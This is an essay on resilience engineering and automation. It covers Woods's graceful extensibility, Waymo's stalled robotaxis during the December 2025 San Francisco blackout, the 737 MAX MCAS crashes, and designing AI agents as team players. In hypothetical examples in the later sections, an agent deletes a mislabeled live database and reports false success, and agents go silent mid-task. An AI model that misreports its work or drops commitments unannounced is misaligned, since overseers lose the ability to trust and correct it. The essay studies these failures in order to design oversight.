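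Ashby's law doesn't require the controller to be human. His examples of regulators include thermostats and shells, and software that reacts within milliseconds can counter disturbances that no person could. Sharma and Pursiainen would let such software balance the load on a power grid without routine human intervention. They want people in charge during unexpected crises because people are better at interpreting context and making moral judgments. That may be a good reason, but it rests on evidence about people and machines rather than on Ashby's law.

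Ashby takes the table of disturbances and responses as given. Resilience engineers worry most about disturbances that nobody has listed and responses whose effects turn out to differ from those in the table, and nobody can calculate the requisite variety for these.

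## Graceful extensibility and the saturation of automated fleets

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, published in 2018, deals with surprises that nobody has listed. It is meant to explain why some systems keep adapting for decades while others adapt well once and collapse when conditions change again. Woods derives it from two assumptions, that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) says that these assumptions sound banal but that engineers often forget them when designing systems.

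The theory describes any system as a network of *units of adaptive behavior*. A unit is anything that can change what it does when events change, such as a nurse, a ward or a hospital, so large units contain smaller ones. Each unit has a limited range of responses, and its *capacity for maneuver* is the part of that range still unused. *Saturation* occurs when current demands have used up that capacity.

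Suppose an emergency room can treat ten serious cases at once. It can take six patients from a bus crash if it already has two, but the same crash would saturate it if it already had seven, even with the same staff and equipment. How close a unit is to saturation therefore depends on its current workload as well as its resources.

### Ten proto-theorems

Woods calls his ten statements proto-theorems. They are closer to working principles than to anything a mathematician would accept as proved. Three of them concern the risk of saturation:

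1. Every unit has a limit to how far it can adapt.
2. Events will keep occurring near that limit and beyond it.
3. Every unit therefore needs some way to extend its range as it approaches saturation.

Three more are about networks of units:

4. No unit's own range is ever large enough, so units have to coordinate.
5. What neighboring units do can increase or reduce a unit's capacity for maneuver.
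6. Pressure from other units changes the trade-offs a unit faces and pushes it toward a different way of operating.

The other four describe constraints that every unit has to work around:

7. Performing well far from saturation and performing well close to it are different abilities. A unit needs both, and each limits the other.
8. Every unit acts from one position in the network, and no position is best.
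9. Any unit's view of events is partial, though comparing it with other views improves it.
10. Units usually misjudge how much they and their neighbors can handle, so they have to keep correcting their estimates.

The fourth statement contains most of the theory's practical advice. A unit near saturation has trouble extending itself because the people who would have to find extra help are already too busy. The help has to come from neighbors with spare capacity, and giving it uses some of that capacity. A ward that lends a nurse tonight has less slack on its own shift. Its staff will probably be more willing to lend her if they expect to borrow one next week.

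Keeping a very large reserve would not reliably free a unit from this dependence. A reserve that sits idle on most days is an obvious target when managers look for savings, and some event could still exceed a reserve of any size.

### Three ways to break down

Woods and Matthieu Branlat used urban firefighting to illustrate the three ways brittle systems break down. One is *decompensation*, or running out of responses while the problem grows. A fire commander risks this if he waits until he is certain that he needs another crew, because the fire keeps growing while the crew drives there. Commanders therefore hold some crews back and try to avoid an "all hands" situation, in which nobody is free for the next surprise.

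Fire crews can also *work at cross-purposes*. Two crews spraying a burning building from opposite sides can endanger each other, and a crew can cut off an escape route its colleagues were counting on.

Getting *stuck in an outdated approach*, as NASA did before the loss of Columbia, develops the most slowly of the three patterns and is probably the hardest to notice from inside, because past success is usually good evidence for a method. Woods recommends a different skill for each pattern: anticipating trouble to prevent decompensation, synchronizing units to stop them working at cross-purposes, and revising methods before a failure forces the change.

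### San Francisco, December 20, 2025

On a Saturday afternoon shortly before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark over much of the city, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections or in traffic lanes.

The most detailed public record is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with state regulators for itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments. According to Waymo disclosures repeated in the filing, 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two per car. In 96 percent of these cases, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to go and retrieve it.

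The 96 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a three-minute stop and a fifty-minute stop count equally toward it. Waymo has kept the durations confidential. The other 4 percent is about 64 stops, which fits the count of at least 63 manual retrievals in the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) summary of a March 2026 hearing. The summary also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably because someone mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

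Some of the stops delayed emergency crews. Dispatchers sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 the city sent firefighters to an active fire near Grant Avenue and warned the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units, and 21 minutes after the warning a dispatcher was on hold with Waymo. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car at the burning substation.

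Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The city's 911 operators received about 40 percent more calls than usual that day, and the fire department received 58 percent more. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

During an earlier emergency, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times. They spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response, until the mayor texted the company.

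San Francisco has an interest in stricter rules for robotaxis, and SFMTA used the filing to ask for them. But the agency acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, and says its records undercount the problem because staff were busy with emergencies. Its clearest comparison is 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday.

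### Waymo's explanation

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the week after the blackout, says that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes ask a remote human helper to confirm that their choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and some cars waited in the street for an answer.

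If this is right, the driving software could usually handle a dark intersection, but the help that the cars shared failed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, reached much the same conclusion from outside the company. He told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't deal with so many cars needing assistance at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

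Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the city sent firefighters to the substation. Reports of stopped cars were most frequent after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending service stopped new trips, but cars already on the street still had to get somewhere through the same dark intersections. This is roughly the form of decompensation that fire commanders worry about, because by the time it was clear that Waymo needed to act, suspending service could no longer work quickly.

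The cars also obstructed other traffic and one another. Most people would want a single car at an intersection to stop and ask for help when it is unsure, but when hundreds of cars did this, they blocked buses and ambulances. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suspects such jams are difficult to clear if the company's system treats each car as independent, because helpers may have to free one particular car before the others can move.

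Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company kept the procedure as its fleet grew and revised it only after it failed.

Firefighters and dispatchers acted as Waymo's neighbors in Woods's sense. By moving cars and waiting on hold, they extended the company's capacity and used up their own on a day when they had much less to spare. At the March hearing, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to remove its cars.

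### A queue of stopped cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo hasn't published the figures for the day of the blackout. The calculation below uses the figure of 70 helpers, but its rates are invented to show how a queue like this behaves.

Suppose each request takes a helper two minutes. One helper can then clear 30 requests an hour, and 70 helpers can clear 2,100. On an ordinary evening, the fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour. During the blackout, each of the 829 cars sends 2.5 more requests an hour, which brings the total to about 3,570.

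| | Ordinary evening | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 1,500 | 3,570 |
| Requests 70 helpers can clear per hour | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Difference | 600 to spare | 1,470 added to the backlog |
| Helpers needed to keep up | 50 | 119 |

The spare 600 requests an hour are the helpers' capacity for maneuver. Once that capacity is used up, delays grow quickly. After one hour of blackout, 1,470 requests are waiting, and a new one faces a 42-minute wait. After two hours, 2,940 are waiting, and the wait is 84 minutes. If demand then drops back to its ordinary level, the helpers can clear only 600 of the waiting requests an hour, so the backlog lasts almost another five hours.

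In a real queue, waiting cars block other cars, which then need help too, so the number of requests could keep rising. But a car may also resolve its own question before anyone answers. Senator Edward Markey asked several companies about their remote helpers in February 2026. Neither Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, nor Waymo said in its reply how often its vehicles ask for help. Waymo did say that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a helper responds, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

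That last statement changes the calculation a great deal. If a request takes 20 seconds instead of two minutes, 70 helpers can clear 12,600 an hour, far more than the 3,570 in the invented surge. Since the backlog did happen, the real surge must have been much larger, or the requests took longer than usual, or few of the helpers could answer them. The last explanation is possible because Waymo matches each request to a helper certified for that type. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, because at the hearing Waymo declined to say how many helpers it has for each car.

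### Why the requests came together

At the invented rates, 50 helpers are busy on average on an ordinary evening. If cars need help independently, that number will exceed 70 well under 1 percent of the time. A manager looking at a year of such evenings would conclude that 70 helpers are plenty, and might wonder whether 65 would be enough.

The cars' requests for help are correlated during a blackout, because they all encounter dark traffic signals in the same hour. If Waymo doubled both its cars and its helpers, a citywide blackout would produce twice as many requests, so the wait for an answer would be the same, with twice as many cars stopped in the street. On ordinary days, requests are independent and their number varies proportionally less in a larger fleet, so a large company needs fewer spare helpers per car.

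Human taxi drivers also encounter dark traffic signals at the same time. Each driver uses their own judgment, which is sometimes bad, but they don't all have to wait for the same 70 people.

Sharing helpers between cities is a better protection, because a power failure in San Francisco usually doesn't affect Phoenix, so San Francisco can borrow Phoenix's spare helpers. But sharing can also spread delays, since a routine request from a car in Phoenix may have to wait behind requests from a thousand cars in San Francisco. Smith warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause spiraling delays, worse than the shortage of helpers alone would cause.

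### Does the software fix add extensibility?

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This is mainly robustness, because it prepares the cars for a kind of trouble Waymo has already seen, a citywide blackout. Graceful extensibility depends on operators who can improvise when the trouble is new, as Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) points out. Information about power outages does not help a car improvise when an earthquake has put rubble in the road.

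The fix helps indirectly, because each confirmation a car no longer needs frees a helper for something else. In the invented example, halving the extra requests still leaves about 435 an hour that the helpers can't handle. Cutting them by three-quarters leaves room for about 80 more an hour, which a second problem on the same evening could easily use up. But Waymo introduced the confirmations for safety, so needing fewer of them is an improvement only if the cars' own judgment was usually right. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that it was.

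Other measures come closer to extensibility. At the hearing, Waymo said it had created a triage system for operational problems and increased training for its hotline staff. If triage lets helpers deal first with a car that is blocking an ambulance, it will be useful in an earthquake or a flood as well as in a blackout. SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans, rehearse them with the city and update them as their fleets grow. Rehearsals mostly prepare people for the event they rehearse, but they also let dispatchers learn before an emergency who at Waymo can get a car moved.

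The length of the queue matters much less if a vehicle can get out of the way by itself when nobody answers. Aurora says its trucks should remain safe in that case, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator that its cars stay in control while they wait and can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the helpers. On December 20, many of them stopped in traffic instead. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo because San Francisco streets have fewer free shoulders than a Texas freeway.

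Woods also requires that a unit be able to "adjust how it adapts", a point highlighted in Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* (2021). Waymo did this when it revised a procedure that no longer suited the size of its fleet. It would show sustained adaptability if it reviewed such procedures each time the fleet doubled, without waiting for a blackout. The June calls suggest it had a warning six months earlier, at least about the hotline.

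### When recovery is the surge

The outage at Amazon's cloud service on October 20, 2025 shows how repairing one layer of a system can saturate the next. By Amazon's account, a timing fault between automated processes left DynamoDB, a database service, without a working network address in the company's Virginia region, and engineers had to restore the address by hand. The software that manages Amazon's rented servers depended on that database. When the database came back, this software had so many server records to renew that the renewals timed out, and each failure added work to the queue. Engineers got the software working again by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of it. The delays then caused automatic health checks to take working machines out of service. Companies that run AI agents on such services face a similar risk, because thousands of agents that lose a service together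 will probably all try to reconnect at once.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

Some of the proto-theorems are hard to falsify. The second is that events will occur beyond every unit's limit. Because it sets no time limit, no observation could contradict it. A collapse would count as such an event, and a system that survived for fifty years could still meet one later. The fourth can be defended in a similar way. If Waymo hired enough helpers to get through any blackout alone, a supporter of the theory could always name a larger disaster.

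Explanations that rely on brittleness can be circular, as can those that rely on adaptive capacity. If the only evidence that a system was brittle is that it collapsed, its brittleness can't explain the collapse.

Researchers compared the theory with the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train that ran between Amsterdam and Brussels for less than six weeks before its withdrawal in January 2013. They divided the theory's ten statements into 24 parts and found 21 in the project's records. Capacity for maneuver, the theory's central quantity, was among the three they didn't fully find, partly because nobody had a way to measure it. They chose the train because it failed, and only one of them classified the evidence. A successful train project would probably have matched many of the same statements, since it too would have had limits, surprises and partners who disagreed.

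Other parts of the theory could fail a fair test. The tenth statement holds that units usually misjudge their own capacity. Before an exercise, a researcher could ask twenty robotaxi companies, hospitals or fire departments how many requests an hour they can handle, and then send them that many. If most of the estimates were accurate, the statement would be wrong. To test the fifth statement, which concerns neighbors, the researcher could compare emergency rooms that have similar staff and surges, with and without standing agreements to borrow people from other wards. If those with agreements did no better, the statement would be much less interesting, even if it were not strictly false.

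Tests like these need a measure of remaining capacity taken before the trouble starts. Engineers have begun to build such measures into some controllers. A rough version for a robotaxi fleet wouldn't be hard to make from the number of available helpers, the length of the queue, and how fast each is changing. Waymo presumably has these numbers for December 20. If the city's dispatchers had been able to see them at three that afternoon, they would have known not to count on the hotline.

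## Automation that is wrong, powerful and silent

Many of Waymo's cars stopped when their software needed confirmation. Other automated systems carry on in situations their designers never expected, because nothing in their data indicates a problem. In 1950 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned about such *literal-minded machines*. A literal-minded machine can't detect whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it does what is right for its model even when that is dangerous in reality.

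A thermostat beside an open window is a mild example. Its sensor measures cold air, so it keeps the heating on while the rest of the room gets too hot. The Airbus at Warsaw was a much worse example. The plane was already on the runway, but its software blocked reverse thrust, as it is meant to do in flight.

### What the three words mean

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, 2024), Dekker and Woods argue that Wiener's risk grows as organizations give automation more authority.

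Here, a system is *wrong* when its model doesn't match its surroundings, even if the software has no bugs. It is *strong* when it has a lot of authority to act on its own. On modern airliners, for example, software can take control from the pilots if its inputs indicate that the plane is leaving its safe limits. The designers and the industry, not the pilots, gave the software that authority long before the flight. Even a very simple program can be strong, because strength has little to do with intelligence.

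Automation is *silent* when it has low *observability*, meaning that others cannot readily see what it is doing, why, or what it will do next. In 1989, the aviation researcher Earl Wiener described pilots asking what their automation is doing now and what it is going to do next. A cockpit full of alarms can still be silent in this sense if none of the alarms helps pilots answer these questions. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), in the same journal, argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface conveys this information, including when the automation is performing as designed.

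Dekker and Woods add that such systems are often *difficult to direct*. *Directability* is how easily others can change what an automated system is doing while it runs. An off switch provides only a little directability. Pilots also need ways to correct the automation before they resort to flying by hand, which becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as the automation takes over more of the work.

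### The 737 MAX, step by step

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on March 10, 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to the 737 MAX to bring the nose down if it pitched up too far.

MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights, a false sensor reading led MCAS to treat the nose as dangerously high and push it down, although the plane's attitude was normal.

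MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A pilot who pulls back on the control column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. According to Dekker and Woods, MCAS responded to each pull with twice as much correction in the opposite direction. It also moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots could counter with the electric switches on the column.

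MCAS could stop after 10 seconds, but it started again 5 seconds later if the reading was still in its trigger range. It could therefore push the nose down up to four times a minute, so a crew that had recovered from one push soon had to deal with the next.

The Lion Air pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing hadn't described it by name in the manuals or the training. The company had treated it as unrelated to safety, which removed the usual reasons to add a second sensor input or tell the crews. In 2015 someone at Boeing had asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS activate wrongly, but company test pilots dismissed the concern. The alert for disagreement between the plane's angle-of-attack sensors didn't work on 80 percent of the MAX fleet, and the American regulator, the FAA, learned this only after the first crash. Even a working alert would have shown pilots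 only that the sensors disagreed, not that the MCAS software was moving the tail.

By the time of the second crash, pilots had a recovery procedure. They were to switch off the electric trim, through which MCAS moved the stabilizer, and turn the stabilizer by hand with a wheel. But by the time the crew needed the procedure, MCAS had put the plane into such a fast dive that the force of the air on the tail made this impossible. The procedure might have worked at a lower speed. The only option left was to switch the electric trim back on, which reactivated MCAS while its sensor was still giving wrong readings.

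### Was it just a design error?

Many engineers would say that the 737 MAX crashes can be explained without a general theory. They have long known how to handle an unreliable sensor. Software can compare two sensors and shut the function down if they disagree, or compare three and go with the majority. If MCAS had done either, one false reading would probably not have caused a crash.

Dekker and Woods agree that standard methods could have fixed MCAS, but argue that people treat each such accident as a separate design error, repair that one system, and learn nothing that would help with the next. A second angle-of-attack sensor would guard against bad sensor data, but a system's model can become wrong in other ways. Hidden connections within software, for example, have contributed to radiation overdoses, medication errors by automated pumps and runaway trading programs.

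They also argue that Boeing left out a well-known remedy partly because of commercial pressure, since it was trying to keep MCAS out of the safety analysis and avoid the extra testing that could follow. Another reason they give is that the engineers thought of MCAS as only the control software, without the sensor, the alerts or the pilots' controls. Under that definition, people could claim that the automation hadn't failed.

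This is a good answer about Boeing but a weaker argument about automation in general, because two crashes with the same defect can't show how often better-designed systems behave this way. Dekker and Woods call the risk inescapable. That is plausible if they mean that every system will sometimes have a wrong model, but a wrong model doesn't have to lead to a crash. They also call the solution "straightforward", although their account shows how easily a company under financial pressure can avoid it.

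Other critics say that the pilots could have saved the planes, and according to Dekker and Woods, Boeing still takes this position. Dekker and Woods reply that analysts who later find a way the crew could have recovered have knowledge and time that the crew lacked. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) had already described an accident in which no training, written guidance or likely experience would have protected the crew. It recommends studying how people and automation make sense of a situation together, instead of concentrating on where the people performed badly.

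Governments looked beyond the MAX's sensor problem. Elias (2019), in *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, says grounding the plane prompted reviews of how regulators certify aircraft. Foreign authorities pressed the FAA to review its practice of delegating certification work, although Europe uses similar approaches. Pilot training standards also came under discussion.

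### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Rayo and colleagues, who found that cockpit automation can undermine redundancy, drew on a larger set of eighteen cases in their 2025 study, *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations*. They used a method that Woods's slides call automation-centered process tracing. It follows what the automation did, whereas an ordinary accident investigation often follows what the crew did. The researchers traced how mismatches between the people, the machines and the actual situation developed and how someone resolved them.

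They had six main findings:

1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew and with one another. Some overrule the crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation.
2. Automatic safeguards against failure can themselves fail. A missed fault delays the crew's diagnosis, while a false alert can lead them to do the wrong thing.
3. Connections between automated systems can spread a failure that would otherwise have stayed in one place.
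4. More complex automation can be harder to diagnose, because the cues are ambiguous or too many alerts sound at once.
5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation's settings in step with events. They may not know which system controls what, or that a setting has changed.
6. Crews have limited time to respond, and misbehaving automation can use it up by making events move faster.

The 737 MAX fits most of this list. Its flight-control software, MCAS, moved the tail in response to one bad sensor reading and overrode the pilots, who had to work out the cause while the plane was diving.

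Nearly all the findings describe what automation *can* do, and eighteen cases of trouble are enough to establish that. They can't show how often it happens, because the sample leaves out flights on which the same systems caught a fault and nobody needed to write a report. All six findings are about hindrance, although the title also mentions help. Rayo and colleagues concluded that crews play a central part in resolving these problems by reconfiguring the automation. If designers take away the crew's means of doing this because pilots make mistakes, they also remove a defense against the automation's mistakes.

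### How one system hides another's fault

Rayo and colleagues also found that when one automated system compensates for another, the plane can end up in an unusual state that is even harder to recover from. Leveson's example of an autopilot that compensated for a failing engine is one such case.

Suppose an engine gradually loses power, which pulls the plane to one side. The autopilot can apply up to 10 units of correction, and the fault requires one more unit every minute. For ten minutes the plane flies straight. A pilot who checks the heading sees nothing unusual, because the autopilot is keeping it steady. Then the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. The pilot must suddenly apply all 10 units of correction without knowing how the problem developed.

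In graceful extensibility terms, the autopilot was using up its capacity for maneuver, and nobody could see how much was left. If the cockpit had displayed the correction as well as the heading, the crew could have noticed at 4 units and had six minutes to look for the cause. The better the autopilot masks the disturbance, the longer the crew goes without that information and the larger the problem they eventually face.

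Engineers call a sudden handover of this kind "bumpy". *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) discusses ways to make the transfer "bumpless". One earlier proposal was a more informative display, since pilots often don't know what state the automation is in. A smooth handover matters most during severe anomalies, which the article points out this earlier work didn't consider. The article tries to design a division of control that stays smooth during them.

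Two automated systems can also mask a fault without either one reaching its limit. In February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when one of its altimeters gave a false reading. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, cut the engines to idle as if the plane were about to touch down. The autopilot was using a different altimeter and kept the plane on its descent path by raising the nose, which slowed it further. The path looked right until the plane was close to stalling. By then it was too low for the crew to recover, and nine people died in the crash.

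The Amsterdam crew could have read the falling speed on their instruments, so this automation was less silent than MCAS. What happened may have been automation bias, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* divides into two forms. In *weak automation bias*, people follow a system's cues, or its silence, without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to find. In *strong automation bias*, they follow the system even though they know about the evidence. The article calls the weak form plausibly negligent, which seems harsh when the automation has been reliable on thousands of approaches and the crew is busy preparing to land. The weak form also doesn't describe the Lion Air pilots, who fought the automation with no evidence that MCAS existed.

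### When the automation can talk

An AI agent built on a language model can be wrong in the way Wiener meant. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an old test database, but someone has mistakenly labeled the live customer database "test" in the settings file, so the agent deletes the customer records. Given the label, this was the right action, just as pushing the nose down was right given the sensor reading.

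An agent has a better chance than MCAS of discovering the error. It could look inside the database, find an order from that morning, and ask whether the label is correct, whereas MCAS had one number and no way to check it. Language-model agents are therefore less literal than older automation, provided that they look for evidence against their instructions and can access it.

The agent's power depends on its permissions. If it can only propose deletions, a wrong label wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but an agent with the same access as the engineer who started it can delete the company's records because of that label.

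Agents differ most from cockpit automation in how silent they are, since a user can ask an agent Earl Wiener's questions in plain English and get a clear answer. But observability requires the answer to match what the system is doing. The agent in this example would report that it had deleted the test database. That report would be fluent and consistent with everything in the agent's records, but false, because it would come from the same wrong model of the situation that led to the deletion.

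An agent can report only the errors it detects, so making it more honest would not solve this. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors. In 60 of them, something visibly goes wrong, such as a program crashing. In the other 40, the agent had false information and the task appeared to succeed. If the agent reports 95 percent of the visible errors and none of the others, it reports 57 of the 100. Training it to admit every error it can detect would raise this to 60. To find the other 40, someone needs evidence that doesn't rely on the agent's report, such as a count of live customer records before and after the deletion.

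An agent's explanation is an unreliable guide to its reasons, and it often comes too late. With a summary after 200 steps, even an accurate one, the user learns about a problem only once it has fully developed, as pilots do when the autopilot disconnects. Asking what the agent will do next, as pilots ask of their automation, is more useful because the user gets the answer while they can still stop a deletion.

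Some evidence suggests that AI explanations help less than people expect. Woods's 2025 slides report a study in which AI assistance had both helpful and harmful effects as problem difficulty varied, and the AI's explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and software. The slides don't describe the task or the participants, so the result is a reason for caution and not a general law. One possible cause is automation bias, since a well-written explanation gives a busy user another reason not to check the AI's output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that over-reliance can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

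A company can measure how reliably an agent reports problems before relying on its reports. In a copy of its systems, it could swap the labels on two databases, supply an outdated document, or make a tool report success when it has done nothing. It could then count how often the agent mentions the problem before acting, afterwards, or not at all. The test should include errors that leave no visible trace, because an agent that always reports a crashed program may still miss every swapped label.

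## What makes an AI agent a team player

An agent can report every problem it detects and still be hard to work with, for example if it sends fifty reports to an engineer who has time to read two. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that designers have to build observability and directability into automated systems from the beginning. The 737 MAX pilots had very little ability to see what the plane's automation was doing or to direct it.

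### Joint activity and common ground

*Joint activity* is work by several people or machines who have to coordinate because their actions depend on one another. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004), Klein, Feltovich and colleagues took the idea from Herbert Clark's studies of conversation. In their account, the parties must intend to work together, and each one's actions must affect what the others do. Two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end are only working in parallel.

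The parties also need a *basic compact*, an agreement, usually unspoken, to coordinate and repair misunderstandings. In one of the chapter's examples, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. If she has agreed to lead, she drives more slowly and avoids complicated shortcuts. If a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure she agreed, he may see her turn down several side streets, decide she is lost, and leave. She then circles back to look for him. Under the compact, each has to tell the other before dropping out.

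AI agents can stop working without telling anyone. An agent might promise to report back in ten minutes but hit a spending limit after six, leaving someone waiting for a message that never comes. A separate program that raises an alarm when the agent goes quiet would protect that person better than the agent's promise.

It is harder to say whether an agent can *intend* to work with anyone. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) wrote that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compacts people make. They thought future agents might join a team the way a young child or a novice does. Today's agents are much better at language than that comparison suggests, but their colleagues mainly need to know whether they do what the compact requires, which people can test without settling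 what an agent intends.

*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that the parties share and keep up to date. Klein and his co-authors describe a senior anesthesiologist who returns to an operation, sees a fast heartbeat on the monitor, and remarks on it. The resident replies briefly that this is better than a slow one. The senior doctor learns from this that the patient's heart had slowed and that the resident's treatment had overcorrected it. A stranger would have needed a much longer explanation.

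Putting the same information in front of everyone doesn't guarantee common ground. *Ten Challenges* describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he phoned to make sure.

### The ten challenges

The ten challenges are requirements for a machine that works closely with people. The table groups them by the property they mainly serve and applies them to an imaginary agent that schedules a hospital's operating rooms.

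| Property | Challenge | What the scheduling agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Reveal status and intentions | Show that it is about to move a hip operation, before moving it |
| Observability | Interpret others' signals | Wait when a surgeon starts editing the same list |
| Observability | Help manage attention | Phone about a canceled heart operation, but only leave a note about a five-minute delay |
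| Predictability | Model what others are doing | Infer from three unanswered messages that the ward clerk is overloaded |
| Predictability | Be predictable | Always fill a free slot from the top of the waiting list, so that the ward can prepare the next patient |
| Directability | Accept direction | Let a nurse freeze tomorrow's list without shutting the agent down |
| Directability | Negotiate goals | Ask whether finishing on time still matters more than finishing every operation |
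| Common ground | Keep the basic compact | Warn staff when it loses access to the list of free beds |
| Common ground | Plan collaboratively | Post a draft schedule that surgeons can change in part |
| Common ground | Control the cost of coordination | Put three minor questions in one message |

Some of these requirements conflict. An agent that adapts to each surgeon's habits may become less predictable to the nurses, who work with all the surgeons. Managing people's attention is also difficult, because an alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early or too late. A five-minute delay may be trivial for most patients but urgent for one who has already had an anesthetic.

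Directability can also include much more than the approve, reject and ask buttons that limited the power company's supervisor. *Ten Challenges* recommends policies that people can change while the agent is running, without rewriting its code. A nurse could then let the agent act freely on quiet days and restrict it during an emergency.

### Who needs to know or change what

A programmer can't do much with an instruction to "be predictable". Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method, developed for robots, that turns such advice into specific requirements. A designer who follows it works through four steps:

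1. Break the task into small steps and list what each one takes, such as a skill, a piece of knowledge or a sensor.
2. List who could perform each step and who could support the performer.
3. Rate how well the performer would manage alone and what the support would add.
4. For each kind of support worth having, specify what each party must be able to see, predict and change.

One example is a robot that usually recognizes a coffee mug but sometimes doesn't. The designer rates the robot as less than fully reliable at this step and notes that a person could make it more reliable. For that help to work, the designer has to build features that let the person see what the robot's camera sees, know when the robot will ask for help, and correct it before it picks up the wrong object.

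The method covers both help the performer needs and help that is optional. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds needs help with a heavier box, while a colleague mentioning that it has started to rain is optional help. Johnson and colleagues have observed that how teams handle optional help often separates great teams from good ones. Designers will miss this kind of help if they ask only what an agent can't do.

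Every kind of support also creates new work. A guide dog helps a blind person get around, but the person has to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a company that requires an engineer to approve an agent's repairs has to make sure an engineer is awake to review them. Johnson and colleagues therefore advise designers to provide just enough observability, predictability and directability for the support they have chosen, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

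The method's main weakness is that it starts from a list of expected tasks and situations, which is work-as-imagined. Johnson's team presented its results from a virtual robotics contest with 26 teams as an example of the approach. A contest can show that a team built a good system, but it can't separate the effect of the design method from the programmers' skill.

### One repair, two handovers

Surfing Complexity's *Designing like a joint cognitive system* (2021) says that the most popular example of common ground in software is engineers working together on an incident. The invented incident below involves one engineer and one AI agent.

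An online shop receives 100 orders a minute, and at 2:00 a.m. a quarter of them start to fail. An AI agent restarts the servers, which doesn't help. At 2:12 it switches the shop from its main database to a backup. The backup is four minutes behind, so about 300 recent orders exist only in the old database. Failures fall to 4 percent. The agent suspects that yesterday's software update is causing the rest, and at 2:20 it starts reversing the update on 40 servers, ten at a time. At 2:24 an engineer joins.

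In the poor handover, the agent sends the engineer a short, accurate summary: failures are down from 25 percent to 4, the shop is running on its backup database, and the agent is reversing yesterday's update. The engineer sees the old database sitting idle and follows the usual procedure of erasing it and refilling it from the backup, which destroys the 300 orders. Meanwhile the agent moves on to the next ten servers, and when the failure rate jumps, she can't tell whether her change or the agent's caused it.

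In the good handover, the agent finishes the servers it is working on and waits before starting more. Its message first warns against the mistake she couldn't undo, erasing the old database, which holds the only copy of about 300 orders. It then lists what the agent has tried, separates what it knows from what it suspects, and says that it will continue with the next ten servers at 2:30 unless she stops it. She misreads this and replies that she understands the reversal is on hold until she decides, so the agent corrects her. She tells it to wait, and it confirms that it has stopped.

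Klein and colleagues say that people who join late need to know what has happened so far, including which options are permanently gone, such as when a surgeon has already removed tissue. They also use Clark's idea that a message succeeds only if the recipient notices it, reads it, understands it and acts on it. A thumbs-up from the engineer would have given the agent evidence that she noticed the message, but not that she understood it. Her reply in her own words revealed the misunderstanding in time to fix it.

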